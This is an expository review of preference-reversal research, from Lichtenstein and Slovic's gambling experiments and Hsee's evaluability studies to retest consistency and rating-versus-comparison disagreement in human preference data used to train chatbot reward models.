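In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of bets with about the same expected value (the average payout over many plays). In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected values were $3.95 and $3.94. Their earlier work had suggested that people choose between bets mainly by the probabilities but price them mainly by the amounts of money. If so, many people should choose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the long shot.

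In the first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets and chose one from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In the second experiment, participants instead named the highest price they would pay for each bet. Both experiments used imaginary bets.

The third experiment was much more careful. Fourteen students took part alone and played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings. They made every decision three times, and before the third time the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. After a student named a selling price for a bet, a spin of the wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the experimenter bought the bet for that amount. Otherwise, the student played it. Students therefore did best by naming what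 the bet was really worth to them, because a higher price could only make them miss a good offer and a lower one could only lead to a bad sale.

| Experiment | Students analysed | Price requested | Chose safer bet, then priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, then priced safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
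| 3 | 14 | Selling, real | 56% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of the choices for each type of bet. Indifference between the bets doesn't seem to explain the reversals. Students in the first experiment rated on a four-point scale how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen. When they chose the safer bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later reversed that choice and 3.06 if they stuck to it.

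Random error is a more serious rival explanation, because a careless answer in either task can produce a reversal. To test it, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a student truly prefers the safer bet with the same probability p in both tasks, and gives the wrong answer at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases where both tasks favour the safer bet, d the share where both favour the long shot, b the share of predicted reversals and c the share of opposite ones. The two error rates then cancel out:

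p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side cannot exceed 0.25 for any p. The three experiments gave values between about 0.27 and 0.32, so no pair of error rates fits the data. The model is crude because it gives every student and every pair of bets the same p. It also rules out error only as the sole cause of reversals. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both the response method and random choice.

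The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study with casino patrons in Las Vegas and found reversals both for bets that lose money on average and for bets that make money.

Economists had reason to doubt that people's prices contradict their choices, because such an effect would undermine a theory of markets. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) tried to eliminate the effect with real incentives and other controls. The effect persisted, and reversals were more common with incentives than without. The increase is weaker evidence than the persistence. The usual measure is the share of safer-bet choices that people later reverse, and this share can rise simply because incentives change who chooses the safer bet.

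### Why prices favour the long shot

Suppose a student chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $7. If each price is the amount of cash the student finds exactly as good as the bet, the student values the chosen bet $3.20 less than the rejected one. Either the prices are wrong or the student's preferences are circular.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by offering the student a choice between $5 in cash and each bet. A student who takes the cash over the long shot has overpriced the long shot, and one who takes the safer bet over the cash has underpriced the safer bet. But a student who prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safer bet and the safer bet to the long shot has circular preferences, which explain the reversal without any mispricing. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman,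 1990) reports a test of this kind, in which most reversals came from overpriced long shots and only a small share from circular preferences.

They explain this by scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute carries more weight when the response is on the same scale. A price is an amount of money, so the prize counts for more in pricing than in choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested that people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for everything else, but not far enough. Someone who starts from $16 and cuts it in half still prices the long shot at $8, about twice its expected value. The safer bet's $4 prize needs hardly any adjustment. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for long shots and 7 cents below it for safer bets. One student defended a price by saying it was less than half the prize, although the chance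 of winning was only 7 in 36, and then admitted, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29".

The second experiment provides better evidence than such remarks because its 49 pairs of bets varied in both prizes and losses. The more the long shot's possible loss exceeded the safer bet's, the more students chose the safer bet (a correlation of 0.82 across pairs), but losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with the number of students who priced the long shot higher, but at −0.03 with the number who chose the safer bet. Neither task was simply a noisier version of the other, since each was influenced by a feature of the bets that had little effect on the other.

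Compatibility cannot fully explain why methods disagree, because they can also disagree about options that involve no gamble. In a matching task, people see two options with one figure missing and fill it in so that the options are equally attractive. Suppose one washing machine lasts 8 years and costs £400, another lasts 12 years, and a buyer says the second would be equally attractive at £600. That buyer has valued each extra year at £50. If the second machine costs £700, the buyer should therefore choose the first, but may well choose the second, which implies that each extra year is worth at least £75.

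In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, dealt with such cases by letting the weight of each attribute depend on the task:

value of an option = sum over attributes of (weight of the attribute in this task × score on the attribute)

They proposed that the most important attribute gets more weight in choice than in matching, and called this the prominence effect. People may find it easier to justify a choice by pointing to the most important attribute than by working out an exchange rate between attributes. This kind of method variance is harder to remove than a habit of giving high scores, because it changes how much each attribute counts and so can raise one option while lowering another.

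Results for ratings are mixed. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often in choices than in matching or monetary judgements, with rating scales in between. In the gambling research, ratings of attractiveness agreed with choices, since both depended mainly on the probabilities. Ratings aren't amounts of money, so the prize has no special advantage in them. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the reversal rates for prices to ratings.

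### Judging one option alone or two together

Pricing bets also differs from choosing between them in that people usually price one option at a time. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said that the long shot's worth had changed when it "wasn't being compared with something". In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) tested the effect of comparison by keeping the scale the same and varying only whether people saw one option or both.

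Hsee asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors shopping for a second-hand music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. There were two dictionaries, both from 1993. A had 10,000 entries and was like new, while B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each. Others saw and priced only one.

Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for B, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. Among students who saw only one, A received higher offers. The evidence for that second difference was weak (p = 0.1), but the evidence for a change between the two conditions was strong (p < 0.001). Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, while everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Seeing both books makes the number of entries easier to judge, so it counts for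 more.

A later experiment shows how this works for ratings. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar exam, and groups received different information about the exam.

| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
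|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

The same 300-point gap changed the average rating by 0.71 points when students knew nothing about the exam and by 5.26 when they knew its range. Presumably they cared equally about academic potential in both cases. Similar ratings can therefore mean that people can't tell a good score from a bad one, rather than that they don't care about what the score measures.

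If this is right, information that helps people interpret an attribute should remove a reversal. Hsee tested that with two CD players, one with cleaner sound and the other with room for 20 discs instead of 5. Sound quality was given as a distortion figure that few people could interpret. Students who saw one player offered an average of $212 for the cleaner sound and $256 for the larger capacity. Those who saw both offered $228 and $204, the opposite order. Hsee then told other students the range of distortion figures on the market. They offered $222 for the cleaner sound and $177 for the larger capacity when they saw one player, and $222 and $186 when they saw both. The reversal disappeared, mostly because the separate judgements changed.

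Hsee (1998) provides strong evidence that people can judge options better when they see them together. People valued a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more than a set that contained the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones, but only when they saw one set at a time. The larger set is at least as good because its owner can throw away the broken pieces, and seeing both sets makes that obvious.

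Other reversals are harder to call mistakes. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, in which people judged ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people saw both, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating. Neither group misunderstood the settlements. Seeing both makes it clear that equality costs $100, but it may also make the $100 seem more important than it would feel later, when people have only one settlement to live with.

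This experiment is closer than the bets to a conflict between comparisons and ratings, because it used a choice and a rating scale. But it changed both the scale and the number of options people saw at once, so it cannot show which change mattered. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* separates the two factors for bets. People favoured the riskier bets when they evaluated bets separately, whether they were choosing or pricing, and the safer ones when they evaluated them jointly. This result fits poorly with scale compatibility, which implies that choosing and pricing should differ even when people see the same number of options. People may overprice long shots partly because they see them alone.

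### Rating and ranking what parents value

Someone could have firm principles, which are values in the everyday sense, and still be unsure how to price a bet or a dictionary. Survey researchers have asked people about their principles directly. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared ratings and rankings of the qualities that people want in children, using a national American survey from 1980. *The Measurement of Values for Children* is a longer account of the experiment and describes its design.

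Respondents received one of three forms at random, each listing the same 13 qualities, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Two forms used a kind of ranking, in which people picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. These two forms differed only in whether they referred to "he" or "a child". On the third form, people rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The analysis covered 973 parents.

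The two methods put the qualities in almost the same average order (rank correlation 0.966), with honesty first and "acting like a child should" last in both. A government that wanted to know which qualities the public values most could use either method.

The rankings and ratings led to very different conclusions about how parents differ. The rankings fitted a single dimension, with self-direction (good judgement, responsibility, curiosity) at one end and conformity (obedience, manners, cleanliness) at the other, so parents who valued self-direction more appeared to value conformity less. The ratings needed two dimensions, which had a correlation of +0.678, so parents who valued self-direction more appeared to value conformity more as well.

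Part of this contrast is arithmetic. On the ranking form, one quality gets a score of 5, two get a 4, seven a 3, two a 2 and one a 1, so every parent's scores add up to 39, and a parent can't raise one score without lowering another. If all 13 scores vary equally, the average correlation between them has to be −1/12, or about −0.08, whatever parents value. With ratings, some people use the top of the scale more than others, which is enough to make all the qualities correlate positively. If one parent gives obedience 5 and curiosity 4, and another gives them 3 and 2, both put obedience first, but the two ratings rise and fall together across the parents.

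*The Measurement of Values for Children* treats that habit as a bias and prefers rankings because the habit doesn't affect them. But a parent who cares deeply about both independence and obedience and a parent who cares little about either can fill in the ranking form identically. If the difference between those parents is real, rankings discard information about their values along with the bias.

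To compare the methods more fairly, the study used a weighted difference between the two rating dimensions, which removes the general tendency to rate everything highly. Parents' education, occupational prestige, income, race and religion together explained 44% of the variation in how much they valued self-direction over conformity in the ranking measure, and 27% in the rating measure. Education, occupation, race and income showed the same general pattern under both methods, but religion did not. In the rankings, Protestants and Catholics valued self-direction less than other people did, although the difference was statistically significant only for Protestants. In the ratings, both differences were reversed and neither was significant.

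The better prediction for rankings, 44%, does not necessarily mean that they measure values better. Ranking 13 qualities demands concentration and, according to the study, "considerable cognitive sophistication". If people with less schooling find the task harder and fall back on familiar answers such as obedience, education will predict rankings partly because it predicts how people handle the task. The model for the rankings also fitted poorly, with a fit index of 0.66 where 1 is perfect. Each parent used only one method, so the experiment cannot show whether an individual parent's ratings and rankings agree. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper, mostly using other lists of values, found much less agreement between the two methods for individuals than for averages, chiefly because ratings allow ties.

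The evidence is mixed on which method is better. In those earlier studies, rankings were slightly more stable over time, while ratings predicted other measures somewhat better. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, favored ratings. Krosnick and Alwin, in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), tested the assumption that the associations among values, and between values and other things, stay the same whichever method researchers use. The parental data are evidence against it. They also show that a correlation of 0.966 between averages is weak evidence that the two methods agree, since averaging across people hides most of the methods' disagreement about who values what.

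### Biased reports or constructed preferences

All these results can be interpreted in two ways. The first is that people have stable values and each method distorts how they report them. On this view, the student who prices the long shot at $7 really values it at perhaps $4 and has adjusted too little. Researchers should then look for the method that distorts the reports least, or correct for the distortion.

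The other reading is that people often have no stored preference to report. They work one out when asked, and the question affects the result. Tversky thought that perhaps the main empirical evidence for this view was that people's choices depend on how they are asked. Slovic developed the view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). If it is right, looking for the least biased method may be pointless, because there may be no underlying preference for a method to distort.

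Lichtenstein and Slovic partly tested this by confronting 11 students from the third experiment with their reversals. If pointing out the inconsistency was not enough, the experimenter showed how to exploit it. For example, a student might price the long shot at 700 points and the safer bet at 400, but prefer to play the safer bet. The experimenter could sell the student the long shot for 700, swap it for the safer bet and buy that back for 400. The student would then have no bet and 300 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the cycle. Six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three did so after hearing about this trick. The other two refused to change any, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

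The responses of the nine who gave in are hard to interpret. They may have recognised a mistake, which would suggest that they had a standard to judge it by. But the experimenter had become steadily more insistent, so they may have agreed to be consistent without discovering what they had wanted all along. A student can repair a reversal by changing either the choice or the price, so consistency alone doesn't determine which to change.

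Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to remove the effect, later defended stable preferences more systematically with the discovered preference hypothesis. He accepts that people's first responses to an unfamiliar task can be impulsive and inconsistent, but he argues that with practice, incentives and feedback they find out what they prefer and their behaviour settles down. On this view, the early experiments tested people before they had finished learning what they prefer.

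The best-known evidence comes from *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996), in which people priced bets in markets, including a second-price auction. In the buying version, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. Reversals appeared in the first round. According to Collins and James, Cox and Grether reduced how often they occurred. In some other experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals ran about equally in both directions, as would be expected from random error.

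This supports Plott and helps narrow down which conditions prevent reversals. Incentives alone were not enough in Grether and Plott's experiments. Practice, repetition and real money together were not enough in Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, where students still reversed 56% of their choices for the safer bet. Those students stated all their final prices before playing any of the bets for which those prices counted, so feedback on earlier decisions is plausibly what was missing.

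A market can also bring prices and choices into line without revealing preferences people already had. People who see what others bid may move towards the going rate, and people who lose money on long shots may learn a rule such as "multiply the prize by the chance of winning". Either would make their answers consistent. To show that markets help people discover their preferences rather than teach them how to answer, an experiment would have to find that people's final preferences don't depend on the kind of practice they start with or the market prices they see.

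The evidence seems to fit a position between the two readings better than either extreme. People have stable views about single attributes, such as wanting more money, better odds, cleaner sound and fewer broken plates. But they often lack a fixed rate for trading one attribute against another, and nearly all the reversals involve such a trade. When one option is better or equal in every respect, as with the dinnerware, seeing both is enough for people to pick the better one. When people lack a fact, as with the CD players, supplying it can be enough too. With repeated bets, people can learn from their losses. But people can't learn from a market how much of their own money to give up for equality with a neighbour, or how much obedience to trade for curiosity in their child. Plott's hypothesis has the least evidence behind it in these cases.

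Stable answers over time would not show which reading is right either, because someone who builds a preference from the question will probably build much the same one when asked the same question a month later.

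## How much people disagree with themselves when the method stays the same

If someone compares the same two answers twice and picks a different one each time, any rating that favours one answer will contradict one of the comparisons. Researchers who collected only one comparison and one rating from each person could mistake this inconsistency for a difference between the methods. Disagreement within one method therefore has to be considered first, because it limits how much agreement to expect between two methods, as the correction for attenuation implies.

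### The same comparison three days later

Feedback datasets seldom include two judgments of the same output by the same person. An exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. They gave their preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten participants returned three days later and judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 cases, or 68.0%.

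Suppose that a participant really prefers one answer in each pair, and that each judgement independently picks that answer with probability p. Two judgements match if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

and p = 0.80. Now suppose that comparisons and ratings both measure this person's values perfectly apart from random error, and that each is right 80% of the time. In 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of decisive pairs, where each method favours one of the answers, one method will be right and the other wrong. A study that found ratings and comparisons in conflict on a third of such pairs would have no evidence that the methods measure different things.

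The retest was more consistent when people had started with a strong preference:

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Implied p | Expected conflict between two valid methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 0.85 | 26% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 0.71 | 41% |
| All pairs | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 0.80 | 32% |

A single value of p is therefore a simplification. That alone doesn't change the 32%, as long as the same pairs are difficult with both methods. If pairs that are hard to compare are easy to rate, and vice versa, the methods will conflict more often.

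The more important assumptions are that the participant's preference stays the same for three days and that the errors are independent. Participants who remembered their first choice would look more reliable than they are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in an annotator's state during the work can distort labels systematically. If tiredness pushes every judgement in a session the same way, two methods used in that session will share the error and agree too often.

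The calculation also counts every changed judgement as a reversal. All 75 pairs began with a preference for one answer, but changing that to "about the same" is not a reversal. The paper doesn't report how many of the 24 changed judgements were of this kind, so true reversals may be rarer than 32%. The sample is also small, and a standard 95% interval for the agreement runs from 57% to 77%, which corresponds to p between 0.68 and 0.87. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 75 judgements as independent although they came from ten people.

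A reward model can match people's choices more often than people repeat them. A retest compares two fallible judgements, whereas a model that knew each person's true preference would be compared with only one. By the same calculation, such a model would match about 85% of the "much better" choices. The study's own model predicted 72.8% of them, which the paper describes as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%, but this is still well below 85%.

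If errors are independent, repeating the judgements removes most of the conflict between methods. With p = 0.80, a majority of five judgements is right 94% of the time, and two valid methods that each used five judgements would conflict on only 11% of pairs.

### Easy choices and close calls

People can be far more consistent than this when the choice is easy. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Their larger study analysed answers from 52 people, who judged six pairs up to twenty times each over two weeks. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to spot.

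For three pairs of patients, nearly everyone chose the same patient, and people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on average. For three contested pairs, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions about 76% of the time, so the contested kidney choices were somewhat more stable than the chatbot comparisons.

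Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because on the contested pairs people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. Their answers were also less stable when a model of their own choices gave the two patients similar priority (a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in priority). The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this, so an annotator who keeps switching between two answers may find them about equally good.

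Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6% of predictions, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Limited data explains part of the disagreement within a person, since models of a simulated chooser with fixed rules agreed on only 88.6%. The models used to compare different people were also more precise, because they were trained on all of each person's sessions. Even so, predictions differed nearly as much between one person's sessions as between different people.

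### Different scores for similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two existing sets of ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the same 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. They found that 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

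Neither percentage is a retest error rate. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and giving different scores to different answers is not a contradiction. In a robustness check in the same paper, with the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent, and the paper does not reconcile the two counts. In that check, the rate stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. If the inconsistencies came from people changing their minds about the same thing, they should have become rarer as the prompts became more alike, so differences between the answers are a more likely cause.

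Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, and all 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests. Li and colleagues produced the requests by asking a language model to rewrite each seed prompt at 11 levels of harm, so similar requests can differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in meaning. In one of these, both requests were about a school's records, but the second asked for more personal details. Annotators scored it 23 points higher on average, as the researchers expected, yet gaps like this count towards the 35.7%.

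The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are better evidence. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points, and in another 12.5% they differed by 16 to 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, annotators scored the first request 15 points higher, so either the wording affected the group as a whole or the group saw a real difference. For two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, the averages were almost identical (48 and 49), but 22% of annotators scored the two more than 30 points apart. This looks more like people disagreeing with themselves, although annotators may have read the wording in opposite ways.

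### Forty-four repeated answers

The closest thing to a retest in these data is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which one person scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and assigned it to one of four types, including non-attitudes, where the person has no opinion to report, and constructed preferences, which the person works out on the spot.

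| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | An answer that merely repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing with a statement about leaders of insurrections | 63, 85 |

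The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% is the share of large inconsistencies that are non-attitudes, not the share of all annotations. Estimating how common non-attitudes are overall would also require the number of repeated answers that people scored consistently, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot provide base rates.

The classification is also an interpretation. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. This result follows largely from their method, because they assigned the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, yet the paper treats it as support for the categories. A careless click could also produce a 10 for a greeting. Because the researchers matched cases on prompt, answer and model, a "Hello" at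 the start of one conversation could count as the same item as a "Hello" in the middle of another.

### Leaving out inconsistent annotators

Inconsistency matters more to developers if it changes the final label. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They had no repeated items, so they measured inconsistency indirectly. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy, they divided the variance of the scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of that annotator's scores. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency, but someone who carefully separates mild privacy risks from serious ones could get one without contradicting any earlier score.

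The appendix gives smaller numbers than the headline figure. Its simulation repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether a request was harmful, with 50 as the threshold. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from all of them, changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The two counts add up to 18.7% of the prompts, so the headline figure may combine them. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, so some labels would probably change with any half of the annotators. The simulation has no random halves for comparison.

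The less consistent half of annotators also gave lower harm scores, by 13.2 points on average, so removing them would raise the overall average by about half that. This shift is still substantial, and adding more annotators of the same kind would not average it out, because it runs in one direction. But it doesn't show which half judges harm better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. Screening people in advance by demographic or psychological traits would not help much, since those traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

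### Richer noise models and other objections

Developers already have statistical tools for uneven noise. A Bradley-Terry model can include parameters for each annotator, and a hierarchical model can allow for items that are hard to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models could fit the inconsistencies, but object that the models put different problems on one scale. A score for a greeting may contain no information about values, while a score for the Kanye answer contains some, as long as the framing stays fixed. They also argue that a standard noise model handles a tendency towards leniency poorly.

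The argument about leniency is weaker, since a model can give each annotator a separate average. The argument about different problems is more convincing, because a noise model cannot tell from single judgements whether an annotator doesn't care, isn't paying attention or faces a close call. All three can produce equally erratic data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that noise is sometimes the right description. They write that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

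They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the results, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. But passing a check doesn't rule out a lapse on the next item, and the 47 given to an answer that repeated its prompt looks like one. They argue that systematic errors, in particular, do not average out in large datasets. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across real datasets or how much they harm the resulting models. They also accept that human preference data may become less important, although they expect safety training, personalisation and evaluation to keep depending on it.

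A more practical objection is cost, but they reply that a small number of repeats is affordable. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. At 50 cents a judgement, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough for a good estimate across a large group but not for ranking individuals. With 20 repeats, someone whose true agreement is 68% could easily score from 48% to 88%.

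### Swapped choices and wrong labels

People may also fail to recognise a choice they have just made. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested it with 50 online annotators. Each annotator compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices on a separate page. That page showed only one answer, labelled as the one they had selected. Four times per person, this was the answer they had rejected. Annotators noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9.0%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

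The annotators' explanations suggest that they did have preferences. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. In 21.0% it matched the swapped answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. Many people may have written from memory without reading the page closely. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people explain their choices than about how stable those choices are. The swaps came after the original choice and nobody was asked to choose again, so the swaps do not show that any recorded labels were wrong.

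Wu separately simulated label errors by randomly reversing some of the labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons. For a small model, the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed. For a larger model, it halved at 32.6%. But reversing 10% of the labels reduced the small model's accuracy on test comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points.

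The Bradley-Terry formula explains how the gap can shrink so much while accuracy barely moves. With a true gap of 2, people choose the better answer 88% of the time. If 20% of those labels are reversed at random, the better answer wins 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1, half the original, but the order of the answers stays the same. With limited data, reversed labels can also change the order. When 10% of labels were reversed, the small model changed its preferred answer in 11% of test pairs. Random errors can also have systematic effects. Labels contain no information about preferences when half of them are reversed, but models trained on such labels still tended to give longer answers higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.39).

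The retest calculation implies that 20% of single judgements are wrong, which is past the halfway point for Wu's small model but not for the larger one. This comparison is rough, because Wu added errors to labels that already contained some. The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Human errors probably concentrate on close pairs, as the kidney choices suggest, but the simulation reversed every label in that group, whereas an annotator who guessed would get only about half of them wrong.

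### Consistently judging something else

Perfect consistency would remove all of this noise, but the judgements could still be wrong. The retest equation has a second solution, p = 0.20, because someone who picks the answer they value less 80% of the time is exactly as consistent as someone who picks the answer they value more 80% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for validity but not sufficient. For example, an annotator asked to rate harm might always rate how alarming the wording sounds instead. On a retest, this person would again give 100 to the reactor request that mentions ignoring alarms and 0 to the one that mentions suppressing shutdown, so their ratings would be perfectly consistent.

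## Studies that put the same judgement to people in two ways

A retest shows how consistent one method is. To find out what that method adds to people's values, researchers need to compare it with a second one, and several studies have now collected two kinds of judgement on the same chatbot answers. In the best known study, ratings and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time. Most of that disagreement came from ties and ordinary noise, so the figure is weak evidence that the two methods measure different things, but the same study contains a better argument for that conclusion.

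### Ratings and comparisons that disagreed 60% of the time

The orange-peeling example came from a study by Bansal and colleagues, who collected human judgements of 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen online workers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the answers in each pair. Four people labelled each item, and the researchers pooled the labels of three of them, chosen at random. They then turned the ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. The table gives the share of pairs with each combination of rating and comparison results.

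| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: answer 1 wins | Comparison: answer 2 wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Ratings: answer 1 wins | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Ratings: answer 2 wins | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 100% |

The two methods gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs (13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2), which gives the headline figure of about 60% disagreement. Most of the disagreement came from the 45.0% of pairs for which one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods favoured opposite answers for only 14.2% of pairs, or 34% of those in which both picked a winner. Random error alone would produce a similar share, 32%, at the error rate implied by the three-day retest of chatbot comparisons.

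Ties also mean different things under the two methods. The comparison form discouraged ties by labelling that option "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". People who rated answers saw them one at a time, so they could not know that they were creating a tie.

Bansal and colleagues gave more credit for ties when they measured agreement between people. They checked a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of the other three and gave half a point when only one side called a tie. By this rule, people agreed 62.7% of the time. The same rule applied to the ratings and comparisons in the table gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or about 63%. Ratings agreed with comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons agreed with other people's, so the headline figure does not by itself show any method variance. Neither result is far above the 56% expected by chance from two unrelated sets of labels with these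 shares of ties.

The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the 62.7% compares the majority of three people with a fourth person, while the table compares two majorities of three. Pooling removes some random error, so two valid methods should agree more often in the table. To estimate roughly how much more, suppose each person picks the better answer 71% of the time. A majority of three is then right 80% of the time and agrees with a fourth person on 63% of pairs, as observed. Two such majorities would agree on 68%. The actual figure is 63%, and a method effect could explain the 5-point gap. But with 500 pairs, each measured percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is just possible that the gap is due to chance.

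The disagreements also look like noise. When both methods picked a winner, the two answers' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points if the methods agreed and 1.28 if they conflicted, and the people making comparisons were more divided over the conflicting pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest that when answers are close, people judge by whichever quality the method brings to mind. Random error would produce the same pattern, since close pairs are the easiest to get wrong.

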